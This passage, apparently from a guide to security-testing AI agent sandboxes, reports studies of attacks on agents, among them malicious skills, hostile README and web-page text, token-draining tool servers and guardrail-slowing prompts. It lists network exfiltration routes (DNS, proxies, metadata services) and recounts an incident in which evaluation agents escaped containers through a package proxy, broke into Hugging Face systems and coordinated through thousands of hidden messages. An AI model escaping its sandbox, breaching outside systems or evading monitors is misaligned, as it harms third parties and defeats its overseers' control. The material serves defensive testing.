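Pirch and colleagues compared OpenClaw with three similar agents. IronClaw is a version designed for security, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The researchers tried 16 attacks, some through a malicious skill and others through messages from a person allowed to talk to the agent.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to a clean snapshot before every test. They judged success from outside the agent using eBPF, a Linux feature for observing kernel events. An attack counted as successful if it achieved its goal in any of three trials. Five of the attacks tested the sandbox: changing the agent's program code, extracting its standing instructions, reading secrets from environment variables, reading credentials from a file, and changing the agent's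 settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks, of those applicable | Successful attacks on the sandbox, of five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 1 |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 1 |
| Nanobot, with its sandbox switched on | 7 of 15 | 0 |

OpenClaw did not use a sandbox by default, which explains its result in the last column. The successful attack on IronClaw's sandbox changed the agent's settings, the same weak point that Cymulate found in other products. NemoClaw's container protected most of the host but did little to separate users and skills within it. All five attacks on that separation succeeded, including one in which a user obtained another's secret. A sandbox around the whole agent can't prevent this, because both users' data are already inside it.

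OpenClaw's security audit also used a pattern that recognised a dangerous function call only when the parentheses were on the same line, so a call laid out differently escaped detection.

These results came from one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122b. Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests of OpenClaw and IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, and concluded that the choice of model made a negligible difference to many of the attacks. That holds for IronClaw, where seven attacks succeeded with Qwen and both Gemini models, and six with GPT-5.5. For OpenClaw, the difference was large. Sixteen attacks succeeded with Qwen, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. None of the five attacks on the sandbox worked with GPT-5.5.

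OpenClaw was no better protected in those tests. The researchers largely left the OpenClaw attacks unchanged to save money, so a persistent attacker might do better. The other models also refused some requests that Qwen had carried out, so a tester should record whether the model declined an action or the runtime blocked it.

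## Testing network restrictions

Code that can't escape a sandbox may still be able to send out everything it can read. In the bug-fix example, a malicious package could upload the repository, and any credentials in it, without attacking the kernel or changing a settings file. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, argues that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". Vercel, which published the article, sells hosted sandboxes, but the point also applies to local ones.

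Cutting off the network would stop uploads, but the agent needs to reach its model provider and usually a package registry. Most sandboxes therefore use an allowlist. The tester has to find out whether traffic to any other destination gets through, and where the permitted destinations can connect.

### Six routes and a receiver

The tester sets up a receiver, a server outside the sandbox that logs every connection. The tester also registers a domain name and has the same server answer lookups for it, which translate the name into a network address. As with other canaries, each attempt carries a new random value.

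One of the routes below involves a filtering proxy, which takes requests from the sandbox and forwards only the permitted ones. Another involves a cloud metadata service, which gives a rented machine its settings, often including temporary credentials.

| Route | What the tester sends from the sandbox | What proves a failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | A random value to the receiver, by name and by address, over several protocols | The value appears in the receiver's log | Refuse all traffic by default, and enforce this outside the sandbox |
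| Name lookups | A query for a name under the tester's domain that contains a random value | The query appears in the receiver's log | Apply the allowlist to lookups as well |
| Filtering proxy | A request for the receiver, once through the proxy and once around it | The receiver logs either request | Close every route around the proxy, and have one component both check the destination and connect to it |
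| Local services | A connection to harmless listeners on the simulated host and the local network | A listener logs the connection | Block local and private addresses, with each exception listed |
| Cloud metadata | A request to a stand-in service that holds a fake credential | The stand-in logs the request | Block the address, and give the machine few rights |
| Permitted destinations | A request that makes a copy of the service contact the receiver | The receiver logs a connection from the service | Limit where the service can connect and which functions the sandbox can use |

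The sandbox passes the test for a route if the log shows a control attempt from outside the sandbox but no attempts from inside it. An error message inside the sandbox does not prove that the route is blocked, because data can leave before a command fails.

The tester should repeat the attempts with an empty allowlist, which Tuttle notes some programs treat as no restriction, and again after a restart. Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, when it first created a network. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), it didn't reapply the block when Docker's daemon restarted, so a sandbox that had passed the test could later send ICMP messages to any host.

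### Name lookups in an AWS code interpreter

AgentCore Code Interpreter is a hosted service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which agents run code. AWS originally advertised the service's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". Two security teams separately found that code in this mode could look up any public domain name.

BeyondTrust (2026) ran a command in the sandbox to connect to a receiver. The command appeared to fail, but the receiver had already logged the DNS lookup. A lookup can travel to the server responsible for the domain, and whoever runs that server can read any text placed in the name and put instructions in the answer. BeyondTrust used this to build a two-way channel and send files out through it.

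Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a test that others could copy. It looked up an AWS name that should have resolved, then an unrelated public name, then a name containing a made-up secret under a domain it controlled. The secret appeared in Unit 42's log, in a query from an AWS address. The third lookup is decisive because a resolver may answer a query for a popular name from its cache without sending anything out.

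BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November. In December it said it would change the documentation instead, and it later explained that the sandbox needed lookups to reach Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel in April. The sandbox's behaviour changed three times in under eight months, so a tester should date each result and repeat the test even if the user has changed nothing.

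This was a hosted service, but Docker Sandboxes had the same weakness on users' own machines. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the product's allowlist covered only web traffic, while its name server forwarded every DNS lookup to the host.

Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service gave out credentials without requiring a session token. Requiring a token helps when an attacker can only trick a program into fetching an address, but it does little against code already running in the sandbox, which can request a token itself. In February 2026 AWS made tokens required for newly deployed agents, though the code interpreter still accepts requests with or without one. Limiting what the credentials can do is just as important. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read all of a customer's stored files and secrets. A laptop normally has no metadata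 service, but a coding agent on a rented development machine may be able to reach one.

### Proxies that hold credentials

Some filtering proxies also keep credentials away from the agent. In Vercel's design, as Tuttle describes it, a firewall on the host checks the hostname at the start of each encrypted connection, along with the destination's address. For chosen destinations, the firewall adds the credential after the request has left the virtual machine, so code in the sandbox can use the credential but can't copy it.

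The tester then has to check where the proxy will send the credential. Docker Sandboxes also uses a proxy on the host, and PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw in how that proxy enforced approved destinations. If a third-party agent kit changed after the user had approved it, the proxy could send credentials to a new destination without prompting the user again. The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, until version 0.55.0. To test for this, the tester can load a fake credential, approve a harmless kit, change the kit's destination to the receiver and check whether the credential arrives there.

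### The package proxy in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in containers with no direct internet access. Agents still had to install software, so the company ran its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, a proxy that downloads packages from public registries and passes them on. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the proxy to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, to look for help with their tasks.

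OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that tried to connect directly to the internet on 9 July. The outbound controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the proxy, so a tester who had tried only direct connections would have passed this sandbox.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that if a workload can take over a permitted service, it can also reach whatever that service can. To find everything a sandbox could reach, a tester can list every service it may contact, then everything those services may contact, and so on until nothing new appears. On a developer's laptop, a local package cache might lead to the whole internet, and a tool server to a company database.

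#### A repair that left the route open

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. By 26 May, agents had used the proxy to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of the disallowed access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the proxy to reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' traffic brought the proxy down on 4 July. The next day, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it.

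OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, removed a credential that many containers had shared, and blocked the vulnerable functions. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different unknown flaw.

The repair had closed the known flaws, but the proxy could still connect to the internet. GitLab recommends limiting a proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. With that limit, control of the proxy would have been much less useful, but it could still have done harm because some public registries accept uploads.

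According to Willison, JFrog's later release notes list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI, but no scan could have checked for them beforehand. A tester can instead assume that an attacker has already taken over the proxy, log in to a copy of it as administrator, and try to reach the receiver from there. If the connection succeeds, one flaw in the proxy is enough to open the sandbox. The SharedRoot test similarly started with administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

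GitLab's article describes the escape as taking about an hour, but according to OpenAI's later report, agents had been probing the proxy since at least May. Agents could also reach the internet through the proxy when OpenAI trained the model that led the attack. A few hours of testing without finding a flaw would therefore be poor evidence that such a service is safe.

#### Sandboxes that share a service

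Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the proxy did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents that were supposed to be isolated could see one another's package downloads and could leave messages using only the rights needed to install a package. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

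A permitted service can connect sandboxes to each other as well as to the outside. A tester can check for this by writing a marker to the service from one sandbox and trying to read it from another. On a laptop, for example, a sandbox for a client's confidential project and one for a stranger's repository might share a package cache.

METR's team mostly studied events between 7 and 13 July and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The account of the earlier warnings and the repairs therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

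#### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic from these containers and required them to run in microVMs. It also removed Artifactory from the environment. The company's new design bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached-access service for specific tasks. Separate controls on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster enforce these limits, and a compromised service should not be able to change them. OpenAI announced regular automated tests of the new controls, but its report gives no results.

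Few laptop users will remove their package proxy, so GitLab's other advice is more useful to them. Installing packages only requires downloading files, so the proxy can refuse requests to its administrative functions. Normal package traffic varies little, which makes long connections, large uploads and repeated requests for missing packages easy to notice. These measures limit access through the proxy, but separate tests for tampered artefacts are needed to check that its packages are genuine.

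If the tester replaces the public registry with a local copy, that copy should also have no internet connection during the test.

### Certificate handling in Vercel Sandbox

An attacker may be able to extract data without taking over the permitted service. In October 2026 the security company AIR reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, another hosted service. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While handling the certificate, the server would contact an address chosen by the attacker and pass on data. The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server, so its records looked normal.

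AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had told AIR it needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule this out.

In August, Vercel had offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking its sandbox. The offer explicitly covered the network filter and paid only for live demonstrations (Vercel, 2026). AIR believes the flaw it found is old, so it was probably present during the two-week contest, which suggests that even a well-funded public test can leave a serious route open.

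The same thing could happen with a local agent if an approved server makes requests based on what the agent sends. A public server is usually out of scope, but the tester can run similar software on a test machine and add that machine to the allowlist. The tester can then watch the receiver for connections from the test machine, which would not appear in the sandbox's logs.

Until a repair exists, the safest policy is to open connections only when the work needs them. Vercel's documentation describes a mode that blocks all outgoing traffic, including name lookups, although the default is unrestricted internet access. Tuttle suggests installing dependencies during a trusted setup stage and then removing access to the registry before generated code runs. In the bug-fix example, the test suite could then run offline. A malicious installation script would still run while the registry was reachable,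 so the setup stage shouldn't have access to secrets.

### Red Hat's comparison of one and two layers

In July 2026, Red Hat tested whether a virtual machine and a network filter could make up for each other's weaknesses. It ran the coding agent OpenCode in three Kubernetes pods (units for running containers), each with the same container image and model.

One pod ran inside a Kata microVM without a network filter. Another used NVIDIA's OpenShell, which combines Landlock, seccomp and a filtering proxy but shares the host's kernel. A third ran OpenShell inside a Kata microVM. OpenShell's policy allowed connections only to the model server.

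For the network attack, Red Hat wrote a code change with a hidden instruction to read the agent's environment variables, which can contain credentials, and send them to a receiver. Red Hat then ran the sending step directly instead of relying on the model to follow the instruction, so the test started with hostile code already running.

The other attack used Copy Fail, the kernel flaw described in the section on container escapes, to try to alter the kernel's cached copy of a harmless marker file. Red Hat then started a new, ordinary container from the same image on the same machine and checked whether the marker had changed there too. Red Hat cleared the cache between tests.

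| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending environment variables to the receiver | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Altering a file in another container | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

OpenShell's proxy stopped the network attack because the receiver was not on its allowlist, and Kata stopped the kernel attack. Each layer alone stopped only one of the two attacks, while the combination stopped both. Each attack succeeded in one pod, so a broken test can't explain its failure in the others.

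The comparison is a good but small demonstration. Red Hat sells the Kata-based product and chose two attacks that suited the argument it had already made for using both layers. Copy Fail failed in the microVM because the way Kata shares files gave the exploit no host cache to alter. The result doesn't show what would happen after an attacker took over the guest's kernel, and SharedRoot shows that that outcome depends on what the host shares.

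The result for OpenShell also depends on its settings. Red Hat says that blocking the vulnerable kernel feature with seccomp would break encryption software, while Docker announced that its engine could use seccomp to protect unpatched machines. A tester should try the stricter seccomp filter with the user's software before concluding that a virtual machine is necessary.

Neither attack went through the model server, the only destination OpenShell's policy allowed. A tester could cover that route by taking control of a copy of the model server and trying to reach the receiver from there.

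## Testing limits on machine resources, tokens and cost

A task can exhaust the machine or run up a large bill without crossing the sandbox's boundary. The kernel doesn't track token costs, so a tester has to treat machine resources and token costs as separate budgets.

### Limits on the machine

On Linux, control groups can limit memory, processor time and the number of processes. They can also slow a program's disk reads and writes, but they don't limit disk space, open files or log size, which need other mechanisms.

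| Resource | What enforces the limit on Linux | What happens at the limit | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Control group | The kernel frees what it can, then kills a process in the group | Swap space on disk has a separate limit |
| Processor time | Control group | Processes run more slowly | Nothing ends the task |
| Processes | Control group | New processes fail to start | Existing processes carry on |
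| Disk space | Filesystem quota or fixed-size virtual disk | Writes fail | Many tiny files can use up the filesystem's file entries first |
| Open files | Limit on each process | Opening another file fails | Every new process gets its own allowance |
| Logs | Size cap in the logging program | Old entries make way for new ones | The log may be on the host, outside the sandbox's quota |

macOS has no control groups, and Seatbelt's rules govern access rather than quantity. The practical way to get most of these ceilings on a Mac is a virtual machine with a fixed amount of memory, processor capacity and disk.

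Logs are easy to forget when testing disk limits. By default, Docker on Linux writes a container's output to a file on the host and doesn't trim it. A program that prints the same error endlessly can fill the host's disk while barely using the sandbox's own quota. The agent's session transcripts may grow in the same way.

#### Raising the load in steps

The tester works on a disposable virtual machine, which also needs fixed ceilings so that a failed limit can't freeze the real computer. A test of the memory limit might go like this:

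1. With no task running, the tester records memory use, processes, disk space and open files. A small probe outside the sandbox saves a file every second and records how long this takes.
2. A harmless program inside the sandbox claims half of the permitted memory, then three-quarters, then 90%, and finally slightly more than the limit. It holds each level for a minute.
3. The tester stops early if the probe's delay exceeds an agreed ceiling. The host has then become unresponsive, which is already a finding.
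4. The task ends, and the tester compares the machine with its first state.

The sandbox passes if the program can't exceed the limit, the task stops cleanly, the probe stays within its ceiling, and the machine's resources become available again. Tasks often leave something behind. For example, a test suite may start a web server that keeps running after the agent has finished, and stopped containers still occupy disk space. The tester should compare available memory rather than free memory, which may not return to its original figure because the kernel keeps recently read files in spare memory.

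As a control, the tester repeats the load on a copy without the limit, where the program should get past the level at which it stopped before. The same steps work for the other resources, but a processor limit only slows a runaway program, so the tester also checks that a time limit ends the task.

Several sandboxes can together exhaust a machine even when each stays within its own limit. Suppose a developer runs eight agents at once on a laptop with 16 GiB of memory, each in a sandbox capped at 4 GiB. Every sandbox passes its own memory test, but together they may use up to 32 GiB. The laptop would run out before the sandboxes reached 2 GiB each, half their limit, because the operating system and the editor need memory too. The kernel would then kill a process, which might be outside the sandboxes, such as the editor with unsaved work.

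To fix this, the developer can put all eight sandboxes in one parent control group with a limit such as 10 GiB. The kernel then applies that limit to their combined use and, if they exceed it, looks for a process to kill inside the group. The tester should start all eight sandboxes and raise their load at the same time. Limits on open files and spending also multiply. A hundred processes limited to 1,024 open files each can hold 102,400 open, and eight agents limited to $5 each can spend $40.

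A machine limit can also lead an agent to waste tokens. When the kernel kills a test suite for using too much memory, the agent may see only that the command stopped. If it takes this for a temporary fault, it runs the suite again, and each attempt uses more tokens. A tester should therefore let the agent continue for a while after a machine limit takes effect and watch what it does. The tester should also be able to stop the test from outside the machine, since virtual machines froze in SandboxEscapeBench.

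#### Resource faults in the agent's own code

Some faults lie in the agent program itself. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues argue that agents do not fully control the resources they use for tasks such as downloading files and summarising content. Their tool, AgentDoS, searches agents for flaws that let these tasks exhaust the system.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bounded Autonomy* that AgentDoS uses directed grey-box fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on a large number of generated inputs. A grey-box fuzzer has some information about what happens inside the program, and a directed one uses it to steer later inputs towards chosen parts of the code. The published artefacts for *Autonomy Comes with Costs* include the 20 agent applications from the experiments, but only researchers who pass a review can obtain AgentDoS itself.

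A penetration tester can look for one such flaw without the tool by asking the agent to download and summarise an endless file from a server on the test network. The agent should stop at a stated size, delete the partial file and report the failure. An agent that passes this test may still read a large but permitted file into its conversation, which uses up some of its token budget.

### How tokens add up

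Model providers charge for the tokens an agent sends (input) and the tokens the model generates (output). Each call usually includes the whole conversation so far, so the provider charges for an old tool result again on every later call.

Let b be the number of tokens in the base prompt, which contains the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let t be the number of tokens that each call adds to the conversation and the runtime keeps. The first call sends b tokens, the second sends b + t, and call number k sends b + (k − 1)t. Over n calls, the total input is

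nb + t(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = nb + tn(n − 1)/2.

With b = 5,000 and t = 2,000, a task of 10 calls uses 140,000 input tokens and a task of 40 calls uses 1,760,000. Four times as many calls use more than twelve times as many input tokens because the second term grows with the square of the number of calls.

A single large result can cost more than the rest of the task. If the agent reads a 50,000-token log during the first of 40 calls and keeps it in context, the log adds 50,000 tokens to each of the other 39, or 1,950,000 in total. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines this recurring cost and, according to Chen and colleagues, proposes safeguards outside the model.

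The growth is limited because a model accepts only a certain amount of text at once. The conversation in this example would reach a 200,000-token limit at about the 98th call, after roughly 10 million input tokens in total. Many runtimes then replace older messages with a summary. Providers may charge less for repeated text that they have cached, but the token count stays the same.

Limiting the length of each reply does little to prevent this. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply, 40 calls would produce at most 40,000 tokens of output, but the tool results would still account for most of the 1,760,000 tokens of input. A reply limit also doesn't restrict the number of calls, which only a limit on the whole task can do.

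### Attacks that leave the answer correct

Some attacks make a task expensive without making it fail. A user who checks only the answer has no reason to suspect anything.

#### A malicious tool server

In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls a tool server that the agent already uses. The server makes the agent call it repeatedly and write long, useless arguments each time, and only then returns the genuine result. The attacker changes only text that the server sends, and leaves the model, the user's request and the tool names unchanged.

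The researchers tested six models in a simulator, using 261 requests from one public benchmark and 203 from another, all of which needed only one tool. Each reply was limited to 16,384 tokens, but the attack spread its output over several calls and produced averages of 57,255 to 90,298 output tokens per request. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, and the smallest was about 66-fold.

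The 658-fold increase looks so large partly because Mistral Large averaged only 87 output tokens without the attack. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 57,255 output tokens would cost about 57 cents, which is a nuisance for one request but a serious expense for an agent that makes thousands of them.

In 76% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark, the attack ran as intended and the model still answered correctly. Without the attack, the models succeeded in 84% to 100% of requests. The gap includes both wrong answers and cases in which the model answered correctly but didn't follow the server's instructions.

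When someone runs the model on their own computer, the tokens also use up the machine's resources. While generating text, a model keeps a working record of the conversation in the graphics processor's memory. On the researchers' server, this record went from typically filling less than 1% of the space set aside for it to filling between 35% and 74%. Other work on the same server slowed by about half.

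#### A malicious skill in a real agent

The simulator left out much of what happens in a real agent. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a similar attack with a malicious skill in a full installation of OpenClaw, using paid calls to real models. The skill required several rounds of pointless verification before it released the answer. The study ran the attack at three increasing intensities and disabled scheduled runs to limit the bill.

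| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens, most intense attack | Increase | Estimated cost per request | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.40-fold | $0.02 to $0.29 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.87-fold | $0.01 to $0.02 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.12-fold | $0.19 to $1.01 | No |

The costs are upper estimates because they exclude discounts for cached text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer at the two lower settings, using about four times the usual input.

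The increases were much smaller than in the simulator, partly because the models had a shell and wrote short scripts to produce the long filler text instead of writing it themselves. Gemini generated only 1,273 output tokens in the most intense setting. The rest of its usage was input that the agent sent repeatedly, as the formula predicts, so a limit on reply length would barely have affected it. The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because one counts output and the other mainly input, and because OpenClaw's ordinary requests already contain thousands of tokens of instructions.

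Results also varied between runs. One Gemini run that the paper examines separately used 8.89 times the usual number of tokens, while the median was 16.40 times. It made nine extra model calls and took 56 extra seconds. Whether anyone would notice depends on the interface. A chat window may list every tool call, a terminal may show only a progress message, and a scheduled run may show nothing until the bill arrives.

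#### A problem on a web page

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can place text where the agent will read it, such as a product page or an email. A short piece of text leads the agent to a web page the attacker controls. The page contains a long reasoning problem that appears relevant to the task, and the agent works on it before returning to the user's request. Text on the page also encourages the agent to reason at length in its later steps.

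The researchers tested shopping, email and operating-system tasks. With Llama 3.1 70B, the attack increased the time for a shopping task from 30 to 325 seconds and the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of 9.7. Accuracy was 96.1% with the attack and 95% without it.

These figures describe what happened after the agent opened the page. With full access to the model's internals, which an attacker has for any model with public weights, the researchers got Llama to open it in 95% of shopping tasks. The agent then took up the problem in 92% of cases. Li and colleagues suggest multiplying the two rates, which gives an overall success rate of about 87%. A later comparison in the same paper gives 74% instead of 95% for the same model and kind of task, so the overall rate could be lower. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, without access to its internals, the overall rate was about 48%. Both models are old, so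 these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

#### What monitors missed

Checks for harmful content rarely catch these attacks because nothing in the conversation looks harmful. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues prompted the models to monitor their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and had two safety models review the full record of each run. Each of these checks flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Filters that look for unnatural text also missed them.

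A tester can measure usage instead, by running a task several times with a normal tool server and then with one that gives the same answer only after a fixed number of extra calls. The answers should match, so any alert must come from the difference in calls, tokens or time. The sandbox's owner can then decide how large a difference should stop the task.

### When a guardrail runs out of time

Some agents use a guardrail to judge whether each proposed action is safe. The guardrail is either a second model call or an extra step in the same call. Codex and Claude Code both offer this as an alternative to asking the user. The agent has to wait for the guardrail's verdict, so an attacker who can slow the guardrail can slow the agent.

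Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, lengthened guardrails' analysis with text that resembles a guardrail's own safety checklist. The guardrail processes the extra items as part of its safety check. In tests of the guardrails alone, this made the analysis 13 to 63 times longer across eight models. Six older techniques, which mostly try to distract a model with unrelated work, increased its length by at most 20%.

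The researchers then tested complete agents. The paper's best-known figure, a 148-fold delay, comes from a single guardrail call that took 730.8 seconds in a system of several agents. Attacks that entered by the same route, messages between agents, caused an eight-fold delay on average. Because the agents shared one guardrail, one poisoned document also delayed unrelated work by other agents, which had to wait between 113 and 146 seconds for the guardrail.

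The test of the coding agent OpenHands is closer to the bug-fix example. OpenHands asks the same model to choose an action and rate its risk. When a repository's README file contained hostile text, the model used an average of 25.9 times as many reasoning tokens. The paper says this would raise the time spent on safety checks from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes per task. That figure appears to be an estimate, since it equals 138 seconds multiplied by 25.9. The paper describes 20 coding tasks, but its results table counts only three for each place where the researchers hid the text.

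The README stays in the repository, so it can affect every later session. It also made the guardrail rate harmless actions as risky, which could block the repair altogether. The researchers did not test the guardrails in Codex or Claude Code because they couldn't observe the guardrails' output. The results are a reason to test those products, but don't show that they have this weakness.

#### Permit or block

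One possible fix is to put a time limit on the guardrail, but the runtime then needs a rule for what happens when there is no verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues compared the options with a web agent on ten shopping tasks. Any time limit they set was 30 seconds.

| Condition | Tasks completed, of 10 | Average delay per step |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 1.28 seconds |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 | 35.28 seconds |
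| Attack, action permitted after a timeout | 6 | 22.30 seconds |
| Attack, action blocked after a timeout | 3 | 57.51 seconds |

When a guardrail timeout allowed the action to proceed, the agent completed a purchase in 11 steps, during which the guardrail timed out 10 times. The agent entered payment details and submitted the order without a review. When a timeout blocked the action, the runtime refused 34 of 55 actions. With only ten tasks, the small differences in task completion mean little, but the unreviewed purchase is a clear failure.

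The average delay in the last row is longer than the time limit. Either some steps included more than one call to the guardrail, or the runtime stopped waiting without ending the call. A tester should check for the second, because a call that keeps running in the background keeps costing money.

The researchers conclude that the attacker wins whether a failed guardrail blocks actions or permits them. That is true of availability, but a blocked purchase only wastes the user's time, while a permitted one can lose money or leak a credential. When the guardrail fails, a local agent's runtime can reasonably block any action that would affect something outside the sandbox and let the operating system's limits contain the rest. In the bug-fix example, the agent could still run the tests but couldn't publish the fix.

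To test this, the tester replaces the guardrail with a stand-in that never responds, then asks the agent to change a canary outside the workspace. The tester repeats the attempt with a stand-in that returns an incomplete verdict, as a guardrail might if it reached its token limit mid-sentence. In both cases, the canary should remain unchanged and the user should see that the guardrail failed. If the runtime asks the user to decide instead, the tester should count how many prompts an attacker could trigger, since users who see many prompts tend to approve them.

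The paper also tested a filter for prompt injection, which gave the hostile text a score below 0.001, where 1 means a certain attack. The researchers argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the false checklist more faithfully. Their web test doesn't fit this well, since the delay was about 28-fold for GPT-4o mini and only 7-fold for DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning. Switching to a more or less capable model may therefore not solve the problem.

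### Total budgets, time limits and loop detection

A total budget limits the tokens, calls or money that a task may use. It should include model calls that the user never sees, such as those for subagents, guardrails and summaries. The tester sets a low budget, runs the stand-in server that requests extra calls, and compares the runtime's count with the provider's usage record, which is authoritative. The tester then restarts the agent, starts a subagent and renames the task to see whether any of these provides a fresh budget.

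The counter should be outside the sandbox and beyond the agent's reach. A hostile package running with the agent's permissions could alter a counter kept in the agent's own files. A gateway on the host or a spending limit at the provider is harder to tamper with, though the provider's limit may take effect late if its usage record lags.

A task can also exceed its token budget if the runtime checks the total only after each call. Suppose a task has used 190,000 of its 200,000 tokens, and the next request contains 15,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 4,000. The runtime would send the request, and the total could reach 209,000. A runtime that reserves the full 19,000 tokens before the call would refuse the request. Reservations also prevent two subagents from both using the last 10,000 tokens at once.

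Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested limits on tokens and tool calls against their malicious server. The limits kept the cost within bounds, but for most models the attack still succeeded by using up whatever the limit allowed. The limits therefore served their purpose, which is to cap the loss, but they don't identify the malicious server, so the same loss can occur on the next task until someone investigates.

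A time limit stops tasks that use few tokens but never finish. To test it, the tester can have the agent run a harmless program that waits forever, then check that every process the agent started ends when the limit expires. Ending only the agent's main process can leave its child processes running.

Loop detection can stop a task before it uses its whole budget. The tester needs several kinds of repetition to find out what the detector recognises:

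- the same call with the same error;
- the same call with one unimportant argument changed;
- calls that each report progress but bring the task no closer to completion;
- an honest task that checks once a minute whether a long build has finished.

A simple detector should catch the first case. It may miss the third, which matches the malicious tool server's behaviour. The last case is a control for false alarms, because useful work can also consist of identical calls.

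### The Bounded Autonomy design

Chen and colleagues combine these defences in one system. A trusted controller outside the agent divides a task into fixed subtasks and passes every model and tool call through a gateway. The attacker can manipulate tool results, documents and error messages but can't alter the controller or bypass the gateway.

Each subtask gets a token budget once. The controller estimates the need from successful, harmless runs, choosing a high value so that most ordinary subtasks will fit. It then calculates

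budget = (1 + ε) × max(estimated need, cost of the first request),

where ε is a safety margin and the cost of a request includes the longest reply it allows. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't renew its budget. If the amount doesn't fit within the overall cap, the controller refuses to start the subtask rather than quietly giving it less.

Before each call, the gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use, and it returns any unused tokens afterwards. The overall cap H always equals the sum of the tokens already used, those reserved for calls in progress, and those remaining in the accounts. If no call exceeds its reservation, the task can't exceed H.

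The gateway also checks for repeated errors, identical calls and a lack of verified progress. These checks follow fixed rules, so they use no tokens and an attacker can't trap the gateway in a long analysis. When it finds a loop, it freezes the subtask. A separate recovery pool, which can't be refilled, then allows a limited number of attempts to resume. If H were 1,000,000 tokens and the pool's share were 10%, all recovery attempts together could use at most 100,000 tokens. Without this limit, an attacker could cause interruptions on purpose to obtain more tokens.

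When a subtask ends, the controller checks the result itself instead of trusting the agent's report. It then replaces the conversation with a short summary built from fixed fields. This reduces the quadratic growth in input tokens. In the earlier example, 40 calls in one conversation used 1,760,000 input tokens. Four subtasks of 10 calls each would use 4 × 140,000 = 560,000, plus the tokens for the summaries.

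Chen and colleagues report that the design bounded token use, reduced the effect of attacks and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. The bound is the most convincing claim because it follows from the way the gateway accounts for tokens, provided that the token counts are accurate and the provider enforces the reply limit. If a call exceeds its reservation, the gateway stops the run, but only after the extra tokens have been used.

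The design suits a company's fixed workflows better than a coding agent on a laptop, because it needs subtasks known in advance and a trustworthy record, such as an order database, to confirm that each is complete. In the bug-fix example, a passing test can't reliably confirm that the bug is fixed, because the agent can edit the test. A developer can still use the budgets that don't renew, the advance reservations and the limited recovery pool, since none of them requires a fixed plan.

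### The cost to legitimate long tasks

Any budget that stops an attack can also stop legitimate work. With the same figures as before, a cap of 500,000 input tokens ends a task after 20 calls, and doubling the cap to 1,000,000 allows only nine more calls. A limit based on short tasks will therefore interrupt long ones much sooner than the owner expects.

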